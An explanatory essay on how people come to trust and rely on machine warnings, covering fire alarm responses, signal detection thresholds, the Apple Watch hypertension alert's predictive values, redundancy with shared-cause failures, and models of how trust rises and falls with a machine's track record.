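# How people come to trust machine warnings, and the risk of relying on a single machine

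## What it means to rely on a machine for warnings

People rely on machines to do much of the work of watching for danger. Smoke alarms, cockpit warning systems and patient monitors detect hazards that a person might notice late or never. People act on the warnings, or carry on because none has come. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have written about this dependence since at least the 1970s, and their findings fall into two contrasting groups.

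Many people stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds. The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026) describes a Malaysian condominium resident, Anna Tee, who heard the alarm at 4am and saw none of her neighbours leaving. She checked the residents' Facebook group, looked for smoke, met a security guard who thought it was a false alarm, and went back to bed. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (1994), Proulx filmed drills in four apartment buildings whose occupants knew a drill was coming that week. They began to leave between 30 seconds and more than 24 minutes after the alarm. In a staged fire described in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), however, volunteers followed a robot away from the marked exit they had come in by, some of them after seeing it make mistakes.

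People who are slow to leave after an alarm do not always distrust it. Kuligowski and Hoskins (2010), in *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire*, analysed questionnaires from 375 people who had been in a 32-storey American office tower when it caught fire. On average they reported spending 10.4 minutes inside before heading for an exit, but about two thirds of them had been on the eighth floor or above, where they twice heard recorded messages saying that they were safe and should wait. Ball and Dadswell (2023), in *Smoke Alarms and the Human Response*, use the same fire to illustrate how people fail to respond to alarms, noting that 65% carried on with what they were doing or waited for instructions. Some of those people were following the recorded instructions.

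### Trust is not the same as behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person could come to harm. The possibility of harm matters because someone who has nothing to lose by following a machine can follow it without trusting it.

*Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, counts this definition of trust as an attitude among the two that researchers cite most. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published the other in 1995, defining trust as an intention, specifically a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust Us* connects the two by proposing that a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk and forms the intention as a result.

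Lee and See use a four-stage scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. A resident might believe that her building's alarm is well maintained, feel confident in it, and intend to leave when it sounds, but stay because she cannot manage the stairs. Her neighbour might think the alarm worthless and leave anyway because everyone else is leaving. An observer who judged their trust by whether they left would be wrong about both. Workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own judgement can also keep people from acting on their trust.

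Lee and See use "reliance" for the general behaviour of depending on a machine. Alarm researchers use the word more narrowly, so "depending on a machine" is less likely to be misread.

### What a smoke alarm can get right and wrong

A smoke alarm either sounds or stays silent, and there either is a fire or there is not. That gives four possible outcomes.

| | Fire | No fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | Hit | False alarm |
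| **Alarm stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

Smoke alarms can miss real fires, though people are more familiar with false alarms, such as those set off by burnt toast. In *Smoke Alarms*, Lilley (2022) reviewed interviews about 17 accidental house fires in New Zealand. In some, the alarm sounded only after the occupants had found the fire, because the detector was behind a closed door, or the fire was smouldering or burning inside a wall or ceiling. In others, the alarm never sounded.

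The table doesn't show whether a person hears the alarm. Ball and Dadswell report a study in which Bruck and Thomas asked parents to set off the alarm nearest their child's bed one to three hours after the child fell asleep. Of the children, aged 5 to 15, 78% slept through 30 seconds of it. Those alarms would count as hits in the table, even though the children didn't wake.

People respond to a machine's silence as well as to its alarms, and Meyer (2004) distinguished the two responses in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. Compliance is acting on a warning, for example by getting up, checking the kitchen or leaving the house. Reliance, in the narrow sense, is taking no precaution because the machine is silent, as when someone goes to bed without looking at the stove. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler treat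 both as tendencies that a person can have more or less of, and they ran an experiment to see how independent the two are. In principle they should be independent, because a false alarm is a reason to doubt the next alarm and a miss is a reason to doubt the next silence. How much doubt is warranted depends on the predictive value, the probability that a given warning or silence is correct.

The compliance rate a researcher reports also depends heavily on whether they count any response to an alarm or only evacuation. Everyone in Lilley's interviews who heard a working alarm went to investigate. Most people would say they took the alarm seriously, but they all did the wrong thing by the standard of the head of Malaysia's fire service, who is quoted in The Star as wanting residents to "evacuate first, verify later".

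False alarms can also lead to misses. Ionisation smoke alarms, which sense smoke through its effect on a small electric current, are more prone to go off during cooking. As Ball and Dadswell note, they are also less likely to be in working order as time passes, presumably because annoyed residents disconnect them, and a disconnected alarm misses every later fire.

### Too much trust and too little

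Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs the task. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it. A single bad outcome does not show which of these a person had. If a machine is right nineteen times in twenty, someone who follows it the one time it is wrong may have been well calibrated but unlucky.

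Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when large differences in a machine's capability make only small differences to how much people trust it. Fire services recommend replacing smoke alarms every ten years, so a tenant's trust has poor resolution if they trust a twenty-year-old alarm as much as a new one. Trust has low functional specificity when people trust the machine as a whole without distinguishing what its parts do well or badly. This mistake is easy to make with warning devices, because a detector may be excellent for one kind of hazard and mediocre for another but show the same green light for both.

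In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the corresponding errors of behaviour, calling overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse". Misuse shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse, they wrote, commonly follows from false alarms, often because whoever set the alarm's threshold did not consider how rare the hazard is. They added a third term, "abuse", for designers and managers who automate a task without due regard for how it affects the people who work alongside the machine. When a resident ignores a detector that was badly placed next to a shower, some of the blame therefore belongs to whoever chose to put it there.

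Researchers often describe two kinds of misuse. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works, as when a householder hasn't tested a smoke alarm in years. Automation bias is following a machine's output over correct evidence from another source, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A person who smells smoke but dismisses it because the alarm is quiet shows automation bias. The two overlap a good deal, since anyone who has stopped checking will also miss whatever the machine misses.

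### Why people hand over the watching

Depending on a machine can still be sensible. People die in home fires about three times as often during sleeping hours as during waking hours, and they cannot watch for fire while asleep. According to Ball and Dadswell, the risk of death in American home fires from 2014 to 2018 was 55% lower in homes with a working smoke alarm than in homes without one. Households that keep their alarms working are probably careful in other ways, so the alarms very likely explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

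People are also bad at this kind of work when awake. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discussed industrial plants and flight decks, where automatic equipment ran the process and a human operator watched for trouble. Citing earlier research on vigilance, Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Serious faults are rare, so very little happens on most shifts, and an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to watch for faults instead.

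Bainbridge then asked who notices when the alarm system itself stops working. If the system has worked acceptably for a long time, the operator will not. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to check its work. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

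Her remedies were modest. She recommended artificial help for noticing rare events, "even alarms on alarms" where necessary, though that leaves open who monitors the topmost alarm. She thought it a mistake to artificially raise the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a control system can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is out of control. A smoke alarm that chirps when its battery is dying is a household example of failing obviously.

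Operators who have only monitored a process for years may also lose the skill to run it by hand, yet they will have to take over when something unusual is going wrong. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control on the night shift unless managers were present. She took this as a sign that people value their skill and want to know they could take over if they had to. Strictly speaking, this was disuse of the automation, but it was understandable.

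Bainbridge's short paper argues from other people's studies and reports no new experiment. It also concerns trained staff whose job is to monitor. A householder has neither the training nor the job, so it is harder to say who would notice a dead alarm at home than in a control room. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge, defends the human role and treats the variability of human performance as an indispensable asset. This view has some merit for warnings, because a person who happens to walk into the kitchen may be the only check the alarm ever gets.

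### When there is only one source

A single channel is one source of safety information with no independent source to check it against. It can be a part inside the machine, such as the one type of sensor in most household smoke alarms. On average, ionisation alarms respond faster to flaming fires, and photoelectric alarms, which detect light scattered by smoke, respond faster to smouldering ones. Some models contain both sensors. The practical difference is disputed. Ball and Dadswell cite an analysis by Milarcik and colleagues, who found that detectors of each type varied so widely that the average gap was statistically negligible, and who thought it more useful to install more detectors. A backup helps only with the faults it covers. A mains-powered alarm with a backup battery has two power supplies but may still have only one way of sensing smoke.

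A machine with several good sensors can still be its user's only source of information, most clearly when the user is asleep. People who are awake can usually find other sources, as Anna Tee did, though hers were weaker than they looked. Neighbours who stay in their flats because nobody else is leaving add no information about the fire, and the guard was only guessing. They were all judging the same alarm, which was still her only evidence about the fire.

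The widest form of reliance is one system serving a whole population. The office tower that Kuligowski and Hoskins studied housed about 4,400 people on a typical day, and a single voice system gave instructions to every floor. Respondents near the fire said they did not hear the alarm or the message until smoke had filled their floor. Neighbors may still warn a household whose alarm fails. But when a shared system fails or gives the wrong instruction, colleagues have all heard the same message or none, so asking one another adds no information. A single failure can therefore do more damage than the failure of a household alarm, even if the shared system has a better record.

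### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether people appear to trust machine warnings too much or too little depends partly on the kind of evidence used. Probability theory can be used to work out how informative an alarm, a silence or a second opinion is. This provides a standard for judging whether someone responded reasonably, but it cannot predict how they will respond. Studies of how trust changes with a machine's track record provide evidence on whether people get closer to that standard with experience. In the laboratory, researchers can vary false alarms and misses separately and measure the effect of each, but the volunteers usually face no real danger and so barely meet Lee and See's condition of vulnerability.

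Staged emergencies produce some of the fear of a real one, but they use small groups and a good deal of deception. They can test whether people who have seen a machine fail will still follow it under pressure. Records of working systems, which cover real hazards and large numbers of people, are the best guide to how often people act on warnings in ordinary life, but they seldom show why someone did not act. Accident investigators can reconstruct minute by minute how a crew or a household came to depend on one faulty source, but they can't tell how common that is, because nobody investigates the days when the same habit did no harm.

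Chatbots are the newest case and the least like a smoke alarm. Tests can measure how often they give wrong safety advice and whether people act on it. Because a chatbot generally answers when asked, its closest equivalent to a miss is a fluent, helpful reply that leaves out the hazard.

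## What an alarm, a silence and a second source are worth

Every alarm measures something that its hazard tends to change, such as smoke in a small chamber, and sounds when the measurement passes a set level. Frying bacon also fills the chamber with smoke, while a smouldering fire behind a closed door may put very little into it. The readings with and without a fire therefore overlap, and no level separates them completely. Signal detection theory, which engineers worked out for radar in the 1950s, describes this overlap and the choice of where to set the level.

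### Where to put the threshold

An alarm's sensitivity is the share of hazards for which it sounds. Its specificity is the share of harmless occasions on which it stays silent. A better sensor can raise both at once. In signal detection theory, a sensor's quality is d′, the distance between its average readings with and without a hazard, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, the reading at which the alarm sounds, is a separate choice. Lowering it catches more hazards but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, while d′ stays the same.

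In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton built four alarms for a simulated mining task. All four had a d′ of 2.32, but their thresholds differed. The table applies the alarms' hit and false-alarm rates to 10,000 occasions, 100 of which involve a hazard.

| Hit rate / false-alarm rate | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% / 3% | 67 | 33 | 297 |
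| 75% / 5% | 75 | 25 | 495 |
| 85% / 10% | 85 | 15 | 990 |
| 91% / 15% | 91 | 9 | 1,485 |

As an alarm catches more hazards, each extra one brings more false alarms. Catching 75 hazards instead of 67 adds 198 false alarms, or about 25 for each extra hazard. Catching 91 instead of 85 adds 495, or about 83 for each. Of these four alarms, a designer who thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm should choose the one that catches 91 hazards, and one who thinks it is ten times as bad should choose the one that catches 67.

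Designers of safety equipment usually treat misses as far worse than false alarms, so they set the alarm threshold low. That makes sense if people act on every alarm, but it ignores users who disconnect the device after many false ones. Designers probably also hear more about misses, which can lead to lawsuits, than about false alarms, which burden the users.

### From error rates to predictive values

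Apple made the opposite choice for the hypertension notification on its watch, which warns wearers that they may have high blood pressure. A light sensor records changes in blood volume under the skin. Software takes a 60-second sample about every two hours, gives each sample a risk score, and notifies the wearer if the average score from waking hours over 30 days passes a threshold. Apple (2025) chose a threshold that favoured specificity, accepting lower sensitivity to reduce false positives. Stanford Medicine (2025) attributes the choice to Sumbul Desai's team at Apple and explains that false positives in a consumer product can erode trust and overwhelm clinics.

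Apple tested the feature on 1,863 adults with no diagnosis of hypertension. They wore the watch for 30 days and took their blood pressure twice a day with an arm cuff, which served as the reference.

| | Hypertension | No hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notified** | 241 | 99 | 340 |
| **Not notified** | 344 | 1,179 | 1,523 |
| **Total** | 585 | 1,278 | 1,863 |

The columns give the published accuracy figures. The watch notified 241 of the 585 people with hypertension, a sensitivity of 41.2%, and did not notify 1,179 of the 1,278 without it, a specificity of 92.3%. Wearers need the rows, because they know whether they have been notified but not whether they have hypertension. Of the 340 people notified, 241 had hypertension, a positive predictive value of 70.9%. Of the 1,523 not notified, 1,179 did not have hypertension, a negative predictive value of 77.4%.

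Those predictive values hold only where about 31% of people have undiagnosed hypertension, as in Apple's study. For any other base rate, meaning the share of people who have the condition before anyone looks at the watch, Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Negative predictive value = (specificity × (1 − base rate)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − base rate) + (1 − sensitivity) × base rate]

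If 300 of 1,000 people have hypertension, the watch notifies about 124 of them and about 54 of the other 700. So about 124 of the 178 notifications are right, and a notification raises the probability of hypertension from 30% to about 70%. Of the 822 people who get no notification, about 176 have hypertension, so silence lowers the probability only to about 21%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, and silence multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the specificity. epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) gives these multipliers, called likelihood ratios, as 5.35 and 0.64. A multiplier of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, so silence, at 0.64, lowers them only modestly.

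A low base rate can make alerts from an excellent detector mostly false. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the United States, compared the watch feature with hospital software that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, in electrocardiograms. The software is much more accurate than the watch feature, with a sensitivity of 68.4% and a specificity of 99.1%. But only about one person in 500 has the condition, so the software's positive predictive value is 13.7%, which means about six in seven of its alerts are wrong. When it gives no alert, the person almost always doesn't have the condition.

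### One watch, different wearers

Base rates also differ among people who wear the same watch. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood* (2026) describes a *JAMA* analysis that combined Apple's accuracy figures with a national survey of American adults. The table gives the probability that a person had hypertension without knowing it.

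| Group | Before | After an alert | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 47% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 63% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 75% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 81% | 34% |

An older wearer whose watch has given no alert is more than twice as likely to have hypertension as a wearer under 30 about whom nothing else is known. Alerts are most often right in the groups where wearers who get no alert are most likely to have hypertension.

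The numbers for age closely match what Bayes' theorem gives if the watch is equally accurate for everyone, which it probably isn't. The FDA summary reports that its sensitivity is lower and its specificity higher in people under 60, after adjustment for other differences. If, for illustration, sensitivity were 52% and specificity 86% at 60 and over, an alert would raise the probability from 45% to 75%, rather than 81%, and silence would lower it to 31%. The groups would rank in the same order, but the gaps between them would be slightly smaller.

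Blood pressure varies continuously, and some of the watch's errors were close to the study's cutoff for hypertension, 130 over 80. Of the 99 people with a wrong notification, 53 had elevated blood pressure just short of hypertension. Of the 344 people with hypertension whom the watch missed, 214 had the milder stage 1 form. The watch caught 53.7% of the more severe stage 2 cases, against 29.6% of stage 1 cases. The number of errors therefore somewhat overstates their harm, though 130 people with stage 2 hypertension still got no warning. All these figures are for the first version of the feature. Christoffel (2026), in *watchOS 27 could make Apple Watch's important new health feature even better*, reported that an upgrade was under FDA review in August 2026.

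### When a warning is worth acting on

Someone who knows the probability p of a hazard still has to decide whether to act. Suppose acting costs C whether or not the hazard is real, and avoids a loss of L if it is. Acting then avoids an average loss of p × L, so it is worth doing when p is greater than C ÷ L.

This rule can justify ignoring most alarms, or all of them. For example, a nurse might work on a ward where 5 of every 100 alarms are real. Answering an alarm delays other patients' care, which does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real one does 10 units. The nurse should answer only if the probability that an alarm is real exceeds 10%, and here it is 5%. Answering all 100 alarms does 100 units of harm, and ignoring them all does 50. Ignoring them is the better policy, even though five patients suffer for it and an inquiry into any of those cases would find that the nurse ignored a correct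 alarm.

If the nurse answers a random 5% of alarms, to match the share that are real, the expected harm is 5 units from the visits and 47.5 from the real alarms that go unanswered, which is slightly worse than answering none. But a nurse who can see from the doorway that a patient is sitting up and talking has a second source of evidence, and can use it to revise the probability that the alarm is real before deciding whether to answer. A low response rate in a hospital's records could therefore come from carelessness or from good judgement.

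The same rule can justify following an alarm that is nearly always false. Suppose only one alarm in 200 in a block of flats means a real fire, and going downstairs means losing half an hour of sleep. Leaving is worthwhile if, in a real fire, it prevents a loss equivalent to more than 100 hours. A resident with 40 years left to live has about 350,000 hours. Even if they count an hour of lost sleep as an hour of lost life, they should leave if doing so cuts their chance of dying in a real fire by more than about 1 in 3,500. Checking the corridor first saves sleep on the 199 nights without a fire but delays escape on the night with one, which is presumably why fire chiefs dislike it. When checking takes almost no time or effort, the rule implies that people should answer every alarm. Zuniga and colleagues' volunteers answered about 97% of alarms, with no reliable difference between the four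 thresholds.

C is not always a fixed number either. Folmsbee, in *How Good is the Apple Watch at Detecting Hypertension?*, imagined 10 million users, 20% of whom have hypertension. The watch would notify 820,000 people with hypertension and 640,000 without it, so 56% of alerts would be right. Folmsbee, a primary care provider, thinks this accuracy does not matter, because 1.46 million people would compete for appointments in a system that is already overwhelmed. Each person who acts on an alert raises C for the others by making appointments harder to get. But his conclusion goes too far, because Apple tells users to take home readings with a cuff for seven days before seeing a clinician, and those readings should weed out many of the false alerts. A more accurate watch would also send fewer healthy people to look for a cuff.

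### When silence should change nothing

The rule also shows when a warning system is of no use to a sensible person. An alert raises the probability of the hazard and silence lowers it, but the system affects the decision only if C ÷ L falls between these two probabilities. If both are above C ÷ L, the person should act whether or not there is an alert, and if both are below it, they should do nothing in either case.

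For a wearer of 60 or over, the probability of hypertension is 81% after an alert and 34% without one. American guidelines recommend an annual blood pressure check for everyone aged 40 and over, which implies that the check is worthwhile at probabilities well below 34%. A silent watch is therefore no reason for that wearer to skip the check. The FDA's conditions for the feature include the sentence "The absence of a notification does not indicate the absence of hypertension." Some patients have drawn the opposite conclusion. In Healthcare Brew (2026), Cohen, who co-wrote an American Heart Association statement on wearable blood pressure devices, describes meeting several who responded to a diagnosis with "Well, my watch didn't alert me!"

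Desai's defence, in the Stanford profile, is that most people with undiagnosed hypertension currently get no alert, so the feature is "better than zero". That is true of people who would never have gone for a check. For people who would have, an alert adds little, and the lack of one can do harm if it leads them to skip the check. Assume that everyone who gets an alert acts on it and that a cuff finds every case. Suppose also that half of the people with undiagnosed hypertension would have had a check anyway. The watch would then reduce the number of diagnoses only if more than about 70% of the people in that half who got no alert skipped their check. If four in five would have had a check anyway, that threshold falls to about 18%. So the watch is most useful to people whom doctors rarely see, and it could do net harm among conscientious patients if they take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

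### Why compliance and reliance come apart

Meyer's 2004 analysis distinguishes how people should respond to a warning system when it sounds an alarm from how they should respond when it is silent. Compliance, or acting on an alarm, should depend only on the positive predictive value, which is the probability of a hazard given an alarm. Reliance, or treating silence as a sign of safety, should depend only on the negative predictive value, which is the probability of no hazard given silence. If a cockpit warning is usually false but never misses a hazard, a pilot may be right to doubt it when it lights up but should still rely on it completely when it is dark.

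Meyer's claim is about how to use the two values once one knows them. Either value can still depend on both false alarms and misses. With the watch at a 30% base rate, doubling the false-alarm rate cuts the positive predictive value from 70% to 53%. Halving the sensitivity has the same effect, because it halves the number of true notifications and leaves the number of false ones unchanged. So a person who learns that a device misses far more than they supposed has a reason to doubt its alarms as well as its silences. For a very good alarm, however, a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 4% doubles the number of hazards it misses but barely changes the positive predictive value.

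People also seldom know either value and have to infer both from experience. A false alarm may be a sign of a badly fitted sensor, which may also miss things, so losing some faith in the silence could be reasonable. This makes it harder to interpret laboratory tests such as the one Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler report in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning*, in which less trustworthy alerts also weakened reliance.

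### What a second source adds

If two monitors each miss 10% of hazards and their failures are independent, both will miss the same hazard 10% of 10% of the time, or 1%. But two smoke alarms of the same make in the same hallway can fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in their design, their age or a closed door between them and the fire. Suppose a tenth of each monitor's failures have a cause that makes both fail. Both then miss 1% of hazards through a shared cause. Each also misses 9% for reasons of its own, and those failures coincide for 0.81% of hazards. In total, the pair miss about 1.8% of hazards, nearly twice the figure for independent monitors.

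Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. It sets a floor that no number of extra monitors can lower.

| Number of monitors | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

Shared causes of failure matter more as monitors improve. If two monitors each miss only 1% of hazards and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, the pair misses about 0.11%, eleven times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. At that point, spending money on a different kind of sensor will usually do more good than buying another copy of the same one.

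Repeating a test on the same machine is an extreme case of two results sharing a cause of error. Apple followed 187 people without hypertension through six 30-day periods. According to the FDA summary, specificity over the whole series was 86.4%, so about 14% got at least one false notification. If each period carried an independent 7.7% chance of a false notification, about 38% would have. The errors evidently cluster in the same people, perhaps because something about their blood vessels produces a signal similar to that of hypertension. Missed cases probably cluster too, in which case a second month without a notification is less reassuring than the first.

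A cuff is a more independent check on a watch, though not a perfect one. Google Research announced a rival watch system in November 2026 in *Detecting signs of hypertension using wearable sensors*. Yesil (2026), *Smartwatch AI Outperforms In-Clinic Hypertension Screening*, describes a trial with 196 participants that compared both the watch and an ordinary blood pressure check in a doctor's office with a cuff that took readings over 24 hours. The watch caught 65.8% of hypertension cases and the office check caught 55.3%, each with a specificity of 90%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss about 15% of cases. If the office check caught none of the cases that the watch missed, they would miss 34%, the same as the watch alone. The real figure is probably in between, because the watch might catch people whose pressure is high only at certain times of day when the office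 check misses them, but borderline cases are hard for both.

The two devices also need a rule for disagreements. The reduction in misses comes from acting when either device gives a positive result, but if their errors are independent, this raises false alarms from 10% to 19%. Acting only when both are positive cuts false alarms to 1% but catches just 36% of cases. A second source therefore changes the threshold for acting as well as adding information, and the better rule again depends on C ÷ L. Acting on either result makes sense for screening, where the next step is cheap, but a doctor would want agreement before starting drug treatment.

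### A person as the second source

Often the second source is a person who is supposed to keep watching while the machine runs. Suppose an operator alone misses 10% of faults, and the company installs a machine that also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the operator checks the dials less because the machine is on, and now misses half of the faults, the joint figure rises to 5%. If the operator stops looking altogether, it is 10%, the same as when the operator worked alone.

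Adding a weaker machine can increase the number of missed faults. An operator who misses 10% of faults when working alone may become less attentive with a machine's help. If the machine misses 59% of faults, as the watch misses 59% of hypertension cases, the two together do worse than the operator did alone once the operator's own miss rate rises above 17%. A supervisor would find such a small lapse in attention hard to notice.

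It is still rational to check somewhat less when the machine is silent. Suppose one shift in a hundred has a fault, and the machine catches 90% of faults and rarely gives false alarms. Its silence then lowers the probability of a fault to about one in a thousand. An operator with other work to do may be right to look less often, and it would be unfair to call that complacency. But managers can't still count that operator as a full second monitor, and the 1% on paper is correct only if they can.

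### Objections to redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that backups can make a system less safe. His main case was the proposal to add more guards at nuclear sites. Any additional guard might be an insider who helps a thief. Guards may also shirk when they think others are keeping watch, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

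The argument about insiders is stronger than the ordinary point about shared causes, because each added unit could itself make all the others fail. Suppose each monitor independently misses 10% of hazards and also has a 1% chance of a fault that disables every monitor, for example by shorting their shared circuit. One monitor then fails to give a warning 10.9% of the time, two fail 3.0% of the time, three 3.1% and four about 4%. Two monitors are therefore the best choice, but someone who considered only the reliability of each monitor would keep buying more.

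Shirking is the same problem as the operator's inattention, except that the person relies on a colleague instead of a machine. Sagan's point about greater risk-taking is less persuasive when the backup is good. A second monitor that cuts misses from 10% to 1.8% would have to lead a household to have more than five times as many fires before it did net harm, which is hard to believe. Net harm is much more plausible when a backup is weak but people think it is strong.

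In *When Failure is an Option* (2009), John Downer, a sociologist who has studied aircraft certification, objected to the calculation itself. Regulators want critical aircraft systems to fail so rarely that no one could run a test long enough to confirm it. Engineers therefore measure the failure rate of each part and multiply the rates together, which is accurate only to the extent that the parts fail independently. Redundant parts also need equipment to detect which of them has failed and switch to the other, and this equipment adds complexity and can itself fail. If the switch between two independent monitors fails 1% of the time, the share of events missed roughly doubles from the 1% that both monitors miss.

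Neither objection is a reason to prefer a single source. In almost all of the examples above, two monitors did much better than one, even with a shared cause. Sagan and Downer do undermine confidence in the exact number, and their criticism is hard to answer with data because telling a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 1.8% would take more than a thousand real hazards. Most warning systems never encounter that many.

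## How trust grows from a track record and how it breaks

People mostly judge a machine by what they have seen it do. Researchers can track how this judgment changes by having volunteers work with a machine, making it fail on a schedule, and asking after each trial how much they trust it.

### The pasteurising plant

In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray studied how trust in automation changes, using a simulated pasteurising plant. Volunteers ran two pumps and a heater, and could control each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. According to Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, the volunteers completed ten training trials and fifty experimental ones over three days, with a pump fault on trial 26 and another on trial 40. After each trial they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. The ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply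 after each fault.

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce:

Trust now = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault now + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × previous performance

Performance is measured as a percentage of the best possible, and fault size runs from 1 to 4, where 4 means the pump was off by about 35%. With performance held constant, a fault of size 4 immediately cuts trust by about 3 points. If the fault disappears, half a point of the loss remains on the next trial and about 0.3 on the one after. If the fault persists, the loss grows towards 4 points. A fault usually lowers production too, and trust lost through poor production recovers more slowly. In his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation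 to automation* (1992), Lee also reported that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials.

In the thesis, people's trust, their confidence in their own manual control and their individual biases together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. Operators checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so a loss of trust had some benefit.

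The equation has two weaknesses. A given fault lowers trust by the same amount whether it follows five good trials or five thousand. With no faults and perfect performance, trust settles at 11.4 on a ten-point scale. Raeth and Reising adapted the equation for fighter pilots by adding a term for danger, which limits how far trust recovers. They ran their version only in simulation, so its output reflects their assumptions about pilots and isn't evidence of how pilots behave.

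### Trust as a weighted count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, avoid both weaknesses by treating trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. They work roughly as weighted counts of the successes and failures a person has seen, plus whatever the person believed at the start. Each success adds a weight to α and each failure adds a different weight to β. The predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

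Trust = α ÷ (α + β)

For example, a person might start with α at 8 and β at 2, and give each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 4.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After ten successes | 18 | 2 | 0.90 |
| After one failure | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| After six more successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |
| After thirty more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |

One failure more than cancels ten successes, and trust needs 36 further successes to return to 0.90. But a failure lowers trust less after a long record. If the failure had come after a hundred successes, trust would have fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95.

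In this model, if the machine's reliability stays constant and the weights are equal, trust settles at the machine's actual success rate. With the weights in the example, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.69, however long the person uses it. The greater harm from failures already enters the decision through the burden of acting and the loss it avoids, so a person who also gives failures more weight when estimating how often the machine fails counts that harm twice.

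Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For each person, the model started from ten trust ratings and then received a new one every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for a third model. When it received a new rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

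Guo and Yang sorted the volunteers into three groups, and the model fit only the group they called "Bayesian decision makers." The trust of the "oscillators" kept swinging up and down, while the "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, whatever the drones did.

### How much depends on the person

A machine's performance seems to affect trust more than anything else researchers have measured. Muir and Moray found in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators of a simulated process plant based their trust mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) analyzed 29 empirical studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* and found that trust was most strongly associated with the robot's performance, moderately with the environment, and hardly at all with characteristics of the person.

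The last of those findings may reflect how little research there was on personal characteristics in 2011. Before their experiment, Yang and colleagues gave volunteers a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust machines. That tendency made a difference to their trust at the end, though a smaller one than the machine's reliability did. Scoring ten points higher on the questionnaire went with about 4.5 more points of trust, while ten more percentage points of reliability went with about 13.

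### Why failures seem to count for more

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each success or failure changed people's trust. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and then gave them 40 recognition tests. In each test, people chose the picture they remembered, saw a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice, and learned whether it was right. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. On a 100-point scale, wrong advice lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points on average, and right advice raised it by 1.2 to 1.9.

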